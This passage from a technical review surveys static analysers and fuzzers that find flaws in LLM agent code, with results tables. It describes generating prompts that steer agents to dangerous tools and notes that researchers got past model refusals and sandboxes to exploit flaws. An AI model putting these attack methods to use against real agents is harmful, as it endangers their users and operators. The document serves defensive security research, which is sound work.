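| LlamaIndex | 22 | 7 | 146 | 27 (18.5%) |
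| Semantic Kernel | 31 | 6 | 41 | 5 (12.2%) |
| CrewAI | 15 | 4 | 947 | 10 (1.1%) |
| LangChain and LangGraph | 27 | 3 | 3,823 | 133 (3.5%) |

Of the five frameworks, LangChain and CrewAI have the fewest descriptions of data movement and by far the lowest shares of flagged projects. People may use these two for safer things, and five frameworks are too few to establish a cause. But AgentFlow can't report a path if any link in it has no description, so the low shares are only weak evidence that those projects are safer.

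On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 links per project. Of two existing tools, Agent-Wiz recovered four nodes and no links, while Agentic Radar recovered 2.5 nodes and two links and failed completely on 29 projects. These counts don't show how much of each tool's output was correct, but they support the claim that tools that only parse syntax miss most of the structure a framework adds.

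AgentFlow doesn't cover finished products such as OpenClaw, or systems for building agents without writing code. It also treats a tool mostly as a single node. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a flaw inside a tool, or in a library it calls, still requires conventional data tracking.

### The problem with a fixed list of sinks

Every tool so far needs a list of dangerous operations, and such a list can report too much or too little. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, a preprint without peer review, illustrates the first problem with three agent tools that make the same system call. In simplified form:

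```python
1  def tool_a(command):
2      run_shell(command)
3  def tool_b(command):
4      command = "date"
5      run_shell(command)
6  def tool_c(command):
7      if command in ALLOWED:
8          run_shell(command)
```

A rule that matches `run_shell` gives the same alert for `tool_a`, `tool_b` and `tool_c`, but only `tool_a` lets the model choose any command. `tool_b` does not use the model's input, and `tool_c` accepts only commands on a fixed list. Cui's analyser, AgentSecGraph, distinguishes them by building a small graph around each dangerous operation. The graph records where the input came from, whether it can influence the operation, what checks surround it, and what effect the operation has.

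Conventional taint analysis can already distinguish `tool_a` from `tool_b`, and with a suitable sanitizer rule it can recognize the check in `tool_c`. AgentSecGraph's more important addition is recognizing where untrusted input enters the code. An ordinary analyser does not treat the parameter `command` as untrusted, because no web request appears in the code. AgentSecGraph has patterns for the ways frameworks register tools, so it can classify `command` as input that a model may supply.

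A list of dangerous operations can also be too short. The email tool in AgentFlow's example contains no call to a mail library, because the sending happens on another server. In the attack on GitHub Copilot's editor settings, the harmful step was writing a file, which it wouldn't be sensible to list as always dangerous. AgentSecGraph still uses a list of operations to decide where to look, and builds no graph for an operation that isn't on it, although the title of Cui's paper suggests an alternative to predefined sinks. Cui says the extra information is meant to supplement the list.

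On 67 agent projects, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 operations to examine in 51 minutes on a laptop. It found evidence that an agent's input or other outside data could influence 41.2% of them, and evidence of some protection around 12.9%. The results were much better for familiar operations than for those that frameworks handle:

| Operation | Number found | Possible influence on the operation | Possible protection |
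|---|---|---|---|
| Writing files | 5,013 | 84.1% | 12.6% |
| Reading files | 4,182 | 65.3% | 25.4% |
| Running commands | 2,722 | 34.3% | 11.6% |
| Calling external tools | 5,344 | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Controlling a browser | 588 | 1.9% | 2.2% |

Part of the difference may be real, but part probably arises because AgentSecGraph follows so little of each program. In Python it traces values mainly within the surrounding function, and in JavaScript and TypeScript it relies on a weaker text search. A framework-specific construct contributed evidence for only 3.1% of the operations, so the results include few of the cases where framework knowledge should matter most.

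None of these figures is a detection rate. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviors in 13 projects and found one confirmed vulnerability, with another awaiting disclosure. The other 20 had protections or limits on their use that made them safe under the conditions tested. This is evidence that a dangerous operation in agent code is often not a flaw, though Cui did not choose the 22 at random.

Cui also reports that AgentSecGraph preserves 91.1% of the relevant context in nine test cases, compared with 20.0% for a list of sinks. The design of the test almost guaranteed this gap, because each case had five pieces of information and a list of sinks by definition contains only one. The result confirms that the graph can store the other four, but not that an analyst who uses it will find more flaws. Recording a check also doesn't show how good the check is. PALChain's list of forbidden names would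 count as possible protection in every version, including the two that researchers bypassed.

### Agents that never stop

Some failures have no untrusted data to track and no dangerous function at the end of the path. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for agents that can keep calling a model or a tool without any effective limit. One of their examples is a planner in a project called LiteRAG. In simplified form:

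```python
1  success = False
2  while not success:
3      plan = model.complete(prompt)
4      try:
5          success = acceptable(parse(plan))
6      except ParseError:
7          pass
```

If the program can't parse the model's plan or rejects it, the program asks for another. Nothing limits the number of attempts, so charges keep growing for as long as the model produces bad plans. This can happen by accident, or a user can cause it on purpose with a request that the model handles badly. In other projects, the program adds each failed reply to the conversation, which makes every call longer and more expensive than the last.

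Taint analysis has no sink to look for here, because line 3 is a normal model call. A rule for `while` loops without a counter would find this example, but it would also flag many harmless loops, such as one that waits for a user to type. It would miss loops written without `while`. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can connect a model step to a tool step and the tool step back to the model, and the framework then repeats the two.

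Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, named after "infinite agentic loops", to find both kinds. It converts a program into a graph of model calls, tool calls, changes to stored state, and the conditions that decide whether to continue. It adds links for steps the framework performs, such as passing a tool's result back to the model. IAL-Scan finds cycles by searching for groups of nodes in which every node can reach every other. It keeps a cycle if the agent can enter it and if each round uses resources or makes the stored state grow.

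The hardest step is deciding whether a limit applies to the whole cycle. The planner has an exit, but the model's output controls it, so IAL-Scan doesn't count it as a limit. A real limit can also cover only part of the cycle. For example, an agent may stop after ten turns, but if an outer loop restarts it whenever an evaluator rejects the result, the restarts may never end.

The graph search produced 340 candidates across 6,549 Python projects. GPT-5.5 then examined short extracts of the code and discarded the candidates that seemed harmless, which left 74. Two researchers reviewed these and confirmed 68 in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. LangGraph and AutoGen, a framework for conversations between agents, accounted for 45 of the 68. In all six false alarms, the cycle was real, but IAL-Scan had not recognized a limit on it, such as a framework's default setting.

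The researchers also removed parts of the tool one at a time:

| Version of IAL-Scan | Candidates | Final alerts | Confirmed loops | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 340 | 74 | 68 | 6 |
| Without framework descriptions | 910 | 276 | 61 | 215 |
| Without the check on limits | 365 | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Without the language-model filter | 340 | 340 | 68 | 272 |

Most of the precision comes from the language model, without which only one candidate in five is a confirmed loop. The paper does not describe a manual review of all 266 candidates that GPT-5.5 discarded, so a few of those may also be real loops. Removing the check on limits has a surprisingly small effect, perhaps because the language model detects many of the same limits in the code.

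The filter also makes the results less repeatable. The graph search produced the same 340 candidates in three runs, but the final alerts covered 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed loops. With a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, the tool raised 136 alerts and covered only 41 of those loops. A team that uses IAL-Scan to approve releases could therefore get different alerts for unchanged code.

Language models without the graph did worse. OpenAI's Codex, which had three minutes per repository, found 50 of the 68 loops and raised 140 alerts. It reached the time limit or failed in 75 of 264 projects, so more time would probably have helped. GPT-5.5, reading files one at a time, found 23, partly because the researchers gave it only part of the code. Reviewing the alerts that only these two methods raised revealed seven loops that IAL-Scan had missed. IAL-Scan's recall is unknown because the comparison covered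 only the 264 projects in which it had already found a candidate.

### What people must write by hand, and what a framework change does

All five tools need human knowledge about agent software, some more than others. How each tool behaves when a framework changes depends on what that knowledge describes.

| Tool | What people supply | Likely effect of a framework change |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith | functions that run code, public functions, a rule for hidden calls | a new search reads the new code, but a new kind of hidden call can break a chain |
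| TaintP2X | which calls return a model's reply, and which operations are dangerous | a renamed model call is no longer a source, so the path disappears |
| AgentFlow | descriptions of 143 constructs in five frameworks, and which tools are sensitive | nodes or links go missing, usually without an alert |
| AgentSecGraph | categories of operation, and patterns for seven groups of frameworks | the operation still appears, but not its connection to an agent |
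| IAL-Scan | descriptions of eight frameworks, including how each one sets limits | missed cycles, and false alarms about limits it no longer recognizes |

LLMSmith needs the least hand-written description of a framework because it analyses the framework's own source code. If LangChain reorganizes its files, the next search starts from `exec` again and follows the new calls. The other tools analyse applications and rely on hand-written descriptions for much of what the framework does. AgentFlow's descriptions take up 2,900 lines, and Wang and colleagues say developers must update them as frameworks change. AgentSecGraph keeps its patterns separate from the rest of the tool, so supporting a new framework means writing new patterns but not designing a new kind of graph.

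The test of IAL-Scan without framework descriptions roughly indicates how outdated descriptions could affect its results. Confirmed loops fell only from 68 to 61, but false alarms rose from 6 to 215, probably because the tool no longer recognized settings such as `max_turns` and so treated limited loops as endless. If a framework renamed one such setting, the effect should be similar but smaller, and developers would at least notice the extra alerts. AgentFlow would usually miss problems instead, because an unrecognized `handoffs` setting removes a link from the graph, and the program then looks safe.

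Such changes are common. LangChain moved its code-running chains to a separate package in 2023, and `AgentExecutor`, the class in LLMSmith's example, now appears in the documentation of the `langchain-classic` package. An analyser that identifies classes by their package needs both the old and new locations, because applications don't all upgrade at once. This matters especially for scans of thousands of GitHub projects, which may use many versions of the same framework.

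Even up-to-date descriptions cover only what the framework defines. Several of the risks AgentFlow missed involved a project's own wrappers around commands or tools, and IAL-Scan has similar trouble with custom schedulers. A company with unusual agent code would have to describe that code too, or check it another way, such as by running the agent with generated prompts, as AgentFuzz does.

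## Testing agents by running them

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs. It doesn't need a description of how an agent framework chooses its tools, because tool selection happens as the framework runs. The hard part is finding an input that leads the agent to the dangerous code. Since 2025, researchers have built four tools that search for such inputs: AgentFuzz, ChainFuzzer, VIPER-MCP and AgentDoS.

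### Why ordinary fuzzing fails on agents

An ordinary fuzzer starts from a valid input, such as an image file, and changes individual bits. If a change brings the program closer to a chosen line of code, the fuzzer keeps the changed input and continues from there. Changing bits in a sentence mostly produces spelling mistakes, which rarely lead a language model to pick a different tool.

The following program simplifies a flaw, since patched, that AgentFuzz found in a popular agent:

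```python
1  tools = {"search": Search(), "web_search": WebSearch(),
2           "permission_search": PermissionSearch()}
3  reply = model.complete(prompt)
4  result = tools[reply.tool].run(reply.content)
5
6  class PermissionSearch:
7      def run(self, content):
8          if "source_doc" in content:
9              return eval(text_after_colon(content))
```

To reach line 9, a prompt has to make the model choose `permission_search` over two similar tools and pass on text that contains a particular word. The model may reword that text, or choose another tool when given the same prompt again. Distance from the sink is also a poor guide, because neither `search` nor `web_search` leads to line 9. Prompts that trigger either tool look equally far away, although the one that triggered `search` may need only a few more words to reach line 9.

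### From a sink to a prompt

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents AgentFuzz. A different team, whose lead author is also named Liu, built LLMSmith. AgentFuzz begins with static analysis, using CodeQL to find every call to a function on a fixed list of sinks, then traces the callers backwards. In the example, the trace stops at `PermissionSearch.run` because line 4 chooses the tool at run time. A purely static tool could not follow the path past that point, but AgentFuzz needs only the names it has collected so far.

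A language model reads those names, infers what the component does, and writes an ordinary request that should make the agent use it. For example, the name `PermissionSearch` suggests a request to search documents with a permission check. AgentFuzz generates one such request as a starting prompt for each chain of calls.

It then runs the prompts, records which functions the agent calls, and gives each prompt a score. With the settings from the paper, the score is:

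F = 0.5·S + 0.5·(1/x) − 0.2·n − 0.1·c

S is a language model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how closely the functions that ran match the target. The distance x is the length of the shortest known route from those functions to the sink, or infinity if no route is known. The penalties depend on how often AgentFuzz has already selected this prompt (n) or any prompt for the same chain (c).

The rating matters far more than the distance. At a distance of one step, the distance term adds 0.5, the same as one rating point. Suppose one prompt triggers `search` and gets a rating of 8, while another triggers `web_search` and gets a 2. With no known route from either tool, the prompts' scores start at 4 and 1. Each time AgentFuzz selects the first prompt, its score drops by 0.3 and the other's drops by 0.1, so the scores are equal after 15 selections. These penalties keep AgentFuzz from working on one unpromising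 prompt indefinitely.

AgentFuzz can change a selected prompt in two ways. If the agent used the wrong tool, a language model rewrites the prompt using the results of earlier versions. If the right tool ran but a condition such as the one on line 8 blocked the path, AgentFuzz calculates a value that would satisfy the condition. It then finds the longest stretch of text shared by the prompt and the tool's argument, and replaces it in the prompt with the new value. When a prompt reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value and monitors the Python program to see whether the value arrives there.

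### AgentFuzz on 20 agents

The test covered 20 open-source agents that run as web services and have more than 1,000 GitHub stars, including AutoGPT, Dify and Langflow. AgentFuzz found 828 calls to sinks, spent up to five minutes on each, and reported 34 previously unknown flaws in 14 agents. The paper lists the number of CVEs as 23, except in one passage where it is 27.

The researchers then exploited all 34 flaws by hand. In 14 cases they had to get around the model's refusals or the developer's instructions, and in five they had to escape a restricted environment for running code. At least 15 of the flaws therefore had neither protection.

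They also ran LLMSmith on the same agents:

| Tool | Flaws found, of 35 | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | 34 | 0 | 100% | 97.1% |
| LLMSmith | 10 | 332 | 2.9% | 28.6% |

LLMSmith had a far lower share of false alarms in its developers' own test on frameworks. It does worse on these applications partly because many of their sinks receive values that no user controls. Its recall would be easier to improve, because 16 of its 25 misses involved functions that were not on its short list of sinks. A longer list might have raised the number it found to 26, probably with more false alarms.

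The 97.1% figure for AgentFuzz's recall is probably too high. It is based on 35 flaws, of which AgentFuzz found 34, including all ten that LLMSmith found. The researchers apparently discovered the other one while checking a random sample of 83 sinks that AgentFuzz had not reported. AgentFuzz missed it because it tests single prompts, and the agent with the flaw, Devika, stores the attacker's text from one message and passes it to the sink only after a second message. At a rate of one miss per 83 sinks, AgentFuzz would have missed about ten flaws among all 794 unreported sinks, but the sample is so small that the true number could be anywhere from one to about 50.

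AgentFuzz also reported nothing for Vanna.AI, despite the charting flaw that JFrog had found there. The paper doesn't discuss this result, but it counts only previously unknown flaws, so the researchers may have left out the known flaw.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues also measured the effect of removing parts of AgentFuzz. Using only its starting prompts, unchanged, the tool still found 25 flaws. When it started from generic attack prompts instead, it found only 19, even though it could change them. For most of these flaws, one request aimed at the right component was enough.

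### When one tool's output feeds another

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a patch for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let whoever wrote the file run code on the user's machine. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that looks for such combinations, which tests of individual tools can miss.

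ChainFuzzer first searches each tool's code for a dangerous call that depends on the tool's input, so a tool that always runs the same command doesn't count. It then works backwards to other tools that could supply that input. It links two tools if one returns something the other accepts, such as a web address, or if one writes to a file or database that the other can read. A language model then discards chains of tools that no realistic task would need.

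To measure accuracy, the researchers drew ten chains from each of 20 agents and compared every link with the code. They confirmed 714 of the 740 links, or 96.5%. Every link was correct in 183 of the 200 chains, a strict precision of 91.5%. The researchers did not measure how many real chains ChainFuzzer failed to extract.

For each chain, a language model then writes a request that takes the agent through the tools in order. ChainFuzzer runs the request, compares the tools the agent used with the intended chain, and repairs the wording, for example by adding a step that creates a file needed later. It accepts a request once the agent has followed the chain five times in a row.

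The researchers tested these repairs on 200 chains, running each prompt ten times. The share of runs that followed the intended chain rose from 27.05% (541 of 2,000) to 95.45% (1,909 of 2,000). The number of prompts that worked five times in a row rose from 19 to 185.

If these were the same 200 chains, as the paper suggests, at least two of the 185 prompts followed a chain with an incorrect link. This can happen because an agent can call tools in the requested order without passing data between them. ChainFuzzer therefore also inserts a test value and checks whether it affects the dangerous call at the end.

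Across the 20 agents and their 998 tools, ChainFuzzer reported 365 flaws in 19 agents, 302 of which required more than one tool. The test value came from the user's message in 225 cases and from outside content, such as a web page, in 140. In those 140 cases, ChainFuzzer still generated the request that led the agent through the chain. An attacker who controls only a web page would have to wait for a user to make a similar request, and Wu and colleagues did not measure how likely that is.

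The 365 findings may also include intended behavior. The paper describes no rule for excluding tools whose purpose is to run commands. It counts a command injection whenever text the tester controls influences a command passed to the system. By that standard, any coding assistant with a shell tool would count as vulnerable. The paper reports no CVEs for these findings, so they have less outside confirmation than AgentFuzz's.

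### Checking MCP servers one by one

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests servers that offer tools to agents under the Model Context Protocol. It excludes tools whose purpose is to run commands. In one server it examined, a tool for writing files copied the file's path into a system command, so text in the path could run as a command. Nothing in the tool's description would have revealed this to an agent.

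The static part consists of custom CodeQL queries that treat the parameters of MCP tools as untrusted and look for command injection, server-side request forgery and path traversal. Other queries identify the tool that contains each suspicious data-flow path. A language model then writes prompts intended to make the agent use that tool, each in four styles. An agent connected to the server tries them while added monitoring code records what reaches the sink.

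VIPER-MCP scores the agent's choice of tool separately from how far the test value gets, because a change that improves one can worsen the other. The value often fails to arrive because the agent alters it. On one server, VIPER-MCP needed eight rounds, partly because the agent kept cleaning up the value before sending it. This accidentally gives users some protection, but the flaw remains in the server, and another agent may send the value unchanged.

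In a scan of 39,884 repositories, VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws, which have received 67 CVEs so far. It counted a flaw only if the test had a visible effect, a stricter standard than ChainFuzzer's for command injection. The scan found about one flaw per 376 repositories, but it may have missed others because it covered only three types of flaw and some servers depend on outside services that were unavailable during testing.

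The team also tested VIPER-MCP on 130 servers with known flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws. It found flaws in 120 of the vulnerable servers and raised no false alarms. MCPSafetyScanner, which probes servers without reading their code, found flaws in 47 and raised 56 false alarms. However, 67 of the vulnerable servers were in the test because VIPER-MCP had already found their flaws. If it found all of those again, it found 53 of the other 63, or 84%. Sun and colleagues attribute the ten misses to types of flaw that VIPER-MCP does not yet cover.

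### Running out of memory or disk space

While IAL-Scan looks for endless loops, AgentDoS looks for agents that let a user fill the server's memory or disk. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) gives the example of an agent that downloads files for literature reviews. A time limit kept each download to about 300 MB, and each chat session allowed only about ten messages. But the agent never deleted the files, even after a session ended. On a server with 10 GB free, 34 downloads over four sessions would fill the disk.

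The right test therefore depends on when the agent frees the data it has stored. If it frees the data after every reply, a single request must exhaust the available resources. If it waits until the session ends, requests in the same session can add up, and if it never frees the data, requests in different sessions can too. AgentDoS uses static analysis to determine which case applies, mainly by checking whether the program deletes the data after replying or when it closes a session. In a sample checked by hand, 95.2% of these classifications were correct.

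AgentDoS found 36 flaws among 2,025 places where an agent might store too much data, affecting 16 of the 20 agents tested. Luo and colleagues report 15 CVEs, all in AutoGPT, AgentScope and SuperAGI. They also gave AgentFuzz the same list of places and the same test for harm, and it found three of 38 known flaws. In 30 of the 35 misses, AgentFuzz's prompts reached the right code but didn't make the agent use enough memory or disk space. Several of the researchers had also worked on AgentFuzz, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

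AgentDoS reports a flaw when the agent stops responding. This is easy to observe, but whether it happens during a test depends on how much memory and disk space the machine has. The researchers gave each agent the minimum hardware it required, or 4 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space if its documentation didn't specify any. A larger server would take longer to fill, so AgentDoS might miss some flaws there because it spends at most 20 minutes on each place it tests.

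AgentDoS's reported recall of 94.7% is doubtful for the same reason as AgentFuzz's. The researchers checked 103 of the 1,989 places that AgentDoS had not reported and found two real flaws. The recall figure counts only those two as missed, but the same rate across all 1,989 places would mean about 39 missed flaws, more than AgentDoS found.

### What a successful attack proves

A static warning identifies code that might be exploitable, while triggering the flaw in a running agent shows that a specific prompt led that version of the agent, with its model and configuration, to the dangerous operation. The test covers any steps along the way that the analyser could not resolve. It also gives maintainers the kind of repeatable demonstration that LangChain asks for in vulnerability reports.

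A test with a harmless value shows less about the damage an attacker could do. A model may pass on a request to print a number but refuse one to delete files, which is why Liu, Zhang and colleagues manually exploited the vulnerabilities they found. A successful test also doesn't show whether strangers can reach the agent in practice, or whether the developer meant to allow the operation.

These tools can confirm only the kinds of harm they are built to detect. ChainFuzzer looks for five types of dangerous call: commands, code, database queries, web requests and templates. The leak of private projects through GitHub's official integration might trigger none of these checks. To catch that leak, a tester would need a rule about which data may go where. The tester could then plant a marked file and check whether its contents leave the machine.

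### What a failed attack leaves open

A test that triggers no flaw may mean that the code is safe, but it may also mean that the prompt was bad, the model refused, or time ran out. ChainFuzzer reports 500 trials on 100 previously confirmed flaws. The unmodified test input triggered the flaw in only 18.2% of trials, compared with 88.6% for modified versions. A tester who tried only the unmodified input could easily have judged many of the vulnerable agents safe.

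Repeating a test several times can still miss a vulnerability. If an attack prompt works in one run out of ten, ten runs will all fail 35% of the time. If it works in one run out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. An attacker who can send thousands of messages may still find such a flaw worth exploiting.

AgentFuzz and AgentDoS set the model's temperature, which controls how much its replies vary, to zero. This makes tests easier to repeat, but an agent deployed at a higher temperature may behave in ways the tests never produced.

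The results also depend on which models the testers use. Sun and colleagues tried five models in each of two roles, writing and scoring the prompts and running the agent that received them. The ranges below cover all five choices for the agent:

| Model that wrote and scored the prompts | Servers with a triggered flaw, of 130 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 to 88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 to 80 |
| GLM-4-32B | 71 to 75 |
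| Qwen3-235B | 20 to 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 to 2 |

With the larger GPT-5.4, the total was 120. The servers' code was the same each time, so the result of zero with Claude Haiku 4.5 was not evidence that the code was safe. The researchers say the result was zero because the model refused to write the test prompts. Changing the model inside the agent made much less difference, at most ten servers.

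A new model can also make an agent vulnerable without any change to the agent's code. In one place that Luo and colleagues checked by hand, an attack was impossible because the conversation would exceed the model's length limit before it filled the server's memory. A model that accepts longer conversations could remove that protection. Developers therefore have reason to repeat these tests when they change models, even if a static scan would give the same result.

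### The cost of testing

| Tool | Model in the tested agents | Time | Model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFuzz | GPT-4o | 69 hours for 20 agents | 0.69 million tokens per agent, at most $6.90 |
| ChainFuzzer | GPT-5.1 | 68 hours for 20 agents | 6.04 million tokens per agent |
| AgentDoS | GPT-4.1 | 119 hours for 20 agents | 9.32 million tokens per agent, about $44 |
| VIPER-MCP | GPT-5.4 | about 15 minutes per server | not given |

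Providers charge for model use by the token, which is a piece of text. These amounts are small for a company about to release an agent, but large for a check on every code change. Most of the effort goes into code that is not exploitable. AgentFuzz's 828 sinks, at five minutes each, account for the whole 69 hours, and only 34 of them produced a flaw. For VIPER-MCP, 15 minutes per server adds up to roughly 10,000 hours of machine time for the full scan.

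The table doesn't include the work of getting each agent to run. People had to install the agents, supply keys, find the address that accepts prompts and add the monitoring code. Luo and colleagues say finding the entry points and adding their monitoring code usually took less than ten minutes per agent. An agent that depends on a company's internal databases would probably take much longer to set up.

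### The static analysis underneath

All four tools use conventional static analysis to decide where to aim their prompts. AgentFuzz, VIPER-MCP and AgentDoS are built on CodeQL, and AgentDoS also borrows LLMSmith's rules for calls that a framework makes indirectly. ChainFuzzer traces data backwards through each tool's code. Without its static search for chains, ChainFuzzer found 63 flaws instead of 365, and VIPER-MCP found flaws in 85 servers instead of 120 without the queries that match suspicious paths to tools.

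Running the agent therefore removes many false alarms but can't catch everything the static search misses. If a dangerous function is not on the list of sinks, the tool never generates a prompt for it. The static step also requires source code, so none of the four tools can, without being modified, test a closed product such as Microsoft 365 Copilot from outside.

These tests also cover only what an attacker can do through an agent's prompts and the content it reads. AgentFuzz, for example, sends its prompts to the chat endpoint. The Langflow flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 and 2026 included missing login checks on other endpoints, which chat messages would not test.
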